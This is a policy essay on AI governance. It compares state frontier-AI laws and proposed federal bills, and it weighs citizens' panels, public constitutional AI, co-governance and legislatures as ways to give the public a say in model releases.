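Three states have passed laws for large AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed three major bills. The news site Transformer compared the federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Who could stop a release |
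|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
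| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | The new regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models cause to outsiders | The new regulator |

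The state laws can punish a developer for breaking its duties, but they don't let an official block a launch. They also give laypeople almost no formal role. California lets members of the public report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office, which is useful after something has gone wrong. None of the proposed federal provisions that Transformer describes gives laypeople a vote or a seat.

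California's law could still help a lay panel indirectly, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework said it would not launch a model until it had met a panel's conditions, launching without meeting them would break the law. The company could rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. For a company of Anthropic's size, $1 million is trivial, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine. This constraint is weak, but a company could adopt it without new legislation.

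Federal proposals would go much further because a regulator could block a release. Under each, someone would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. In June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, officials decided this themselves and gave the company no specific reasons. A statute could require the regulator to publish its standard and to convene a citizens' panel to help set it. Without a duty to convene the panel, the regulator could stop consulting it, as the FDA can with its advisory committees.

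### Giving the public a formal role

Frazier has proposed a public council on AI constitutions, which could give people outside the companies a regular place to argue about these documents. It could also reduce reliance on a few trustees, whose selection Frazier calls "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The council's power would depend on who chose its members and whether developers had to follow its conclusions. If it could only give advice, it would reach L1 on the Democracy Levels, no higher than the companies' own surveys. Constitutions mostly concern how models behave, so the council would need a wider remit to affect a launch date.

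In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that constitutional AI makes a model's principles visible but not legitimate, because the people living under them didn't adopt them. He proposes that citizens deliberate on the principles and adopt a constitution for AI, which would have authority because the public wrote it. General principles are often too vague to settle a hard case, so he also proposes "AI courts" to decide concrete disputes. Developers would train models on both the principles and the courts' rulings.

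Abiri's courts would deal with disagreements about what an agreed principle requires, which defeat most public exercises. A similar body could interpret a public rule about releases. If the rule said hospitals must have a fair chance to protect themselves before a release, the body could decide whether 90 days had been enough. But Abiri's argument relies on a political community that shares the rules it makes, and a global model has users in many communities. A developer could follow different constitutions in different countries while the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't do this with open weights, and launching a model in only one country wouldn't protect the others from an attacker in that country.

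A third approach is co-governance, in which the company and the public would make the decision together. The best-established example in business is in German companies with more than 2,000 staff, where employees elect half the members of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Employees still don't have equal power, because the board's chair has a second vote to break a tie, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. A single lay director on Anthropic's board of seven would have much less power. The other six could outvote her, and she would owe the company the same duties as they did.

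Lay members would have more influence if they shared control over a few decisions instead of holding a minority of seats on a body that decides everything. For example, a law could require both the company and a citizens' panel to agree before the company published the weights of a model above a certain capability. The company would keep its authority over everything else. The law would also need a rule for deadlocks, preferably that the weights stay private while the two sides try again. Unlike Landemore and Tang's global assembly, this panel would have a legal power that governments and companies had to respect.

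### Is this a job for legislatures?

Some people would say that the public already has a body to make such decisions, the elected legislature. Every adult citizen can vote in its elections, and voters can remove legislators who decide badly. Legislators must also weigh AI against the other things people want. A legislature can bind every developer in the country, which no company's panel can do. Himmelreich's preference for making existing government more democratic fits this view.

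The usual objection to relying on legislatures is that they are too slow or too close to the industry. By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of its three major proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. In a poll that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, but Congress has done neither.

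State legislatures have moved faster than Congress, but governors have kept their bans on unsafe releases out of law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying from much of the industry. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the final law left it out after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. This pattern fits the charge of capture, although Newsom said he objected because the bill would have regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people would use them. A simpler explanation for the delay in Congress is that AI is a low priority for voters. They ranked it last among 13 issues in the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation, so a member who ignores it may lose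 few votes.

Legislatures could create the powers that a regulator or panel would use. Their slowness is a much weaker argument against this than against having them approve individual models, which hardly anyone proposes. Cambridge's city council created such powers for DNA research in 1976. The universities complied because the city could forbid the research. The residents on its review board had time to study a subject that councillors could not have mastered alongside their other work. Congress could similarly ban the release of certain models until their developers met conditions that a citizens' panel had helped set.

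That would still leave out people in other countries whom these models could harm. Congress could reserve places on a panel for foreigners, but it could also take those places away, and the people who lost them could not object by voting. Other governments could set conditions for selling a model in their countries, as the European Union already does under its AI Act. This gives a large market some leverage over the company, but a small country has much less. No country's market rules can stop an attacker who runs downloaded weights elsewhere.
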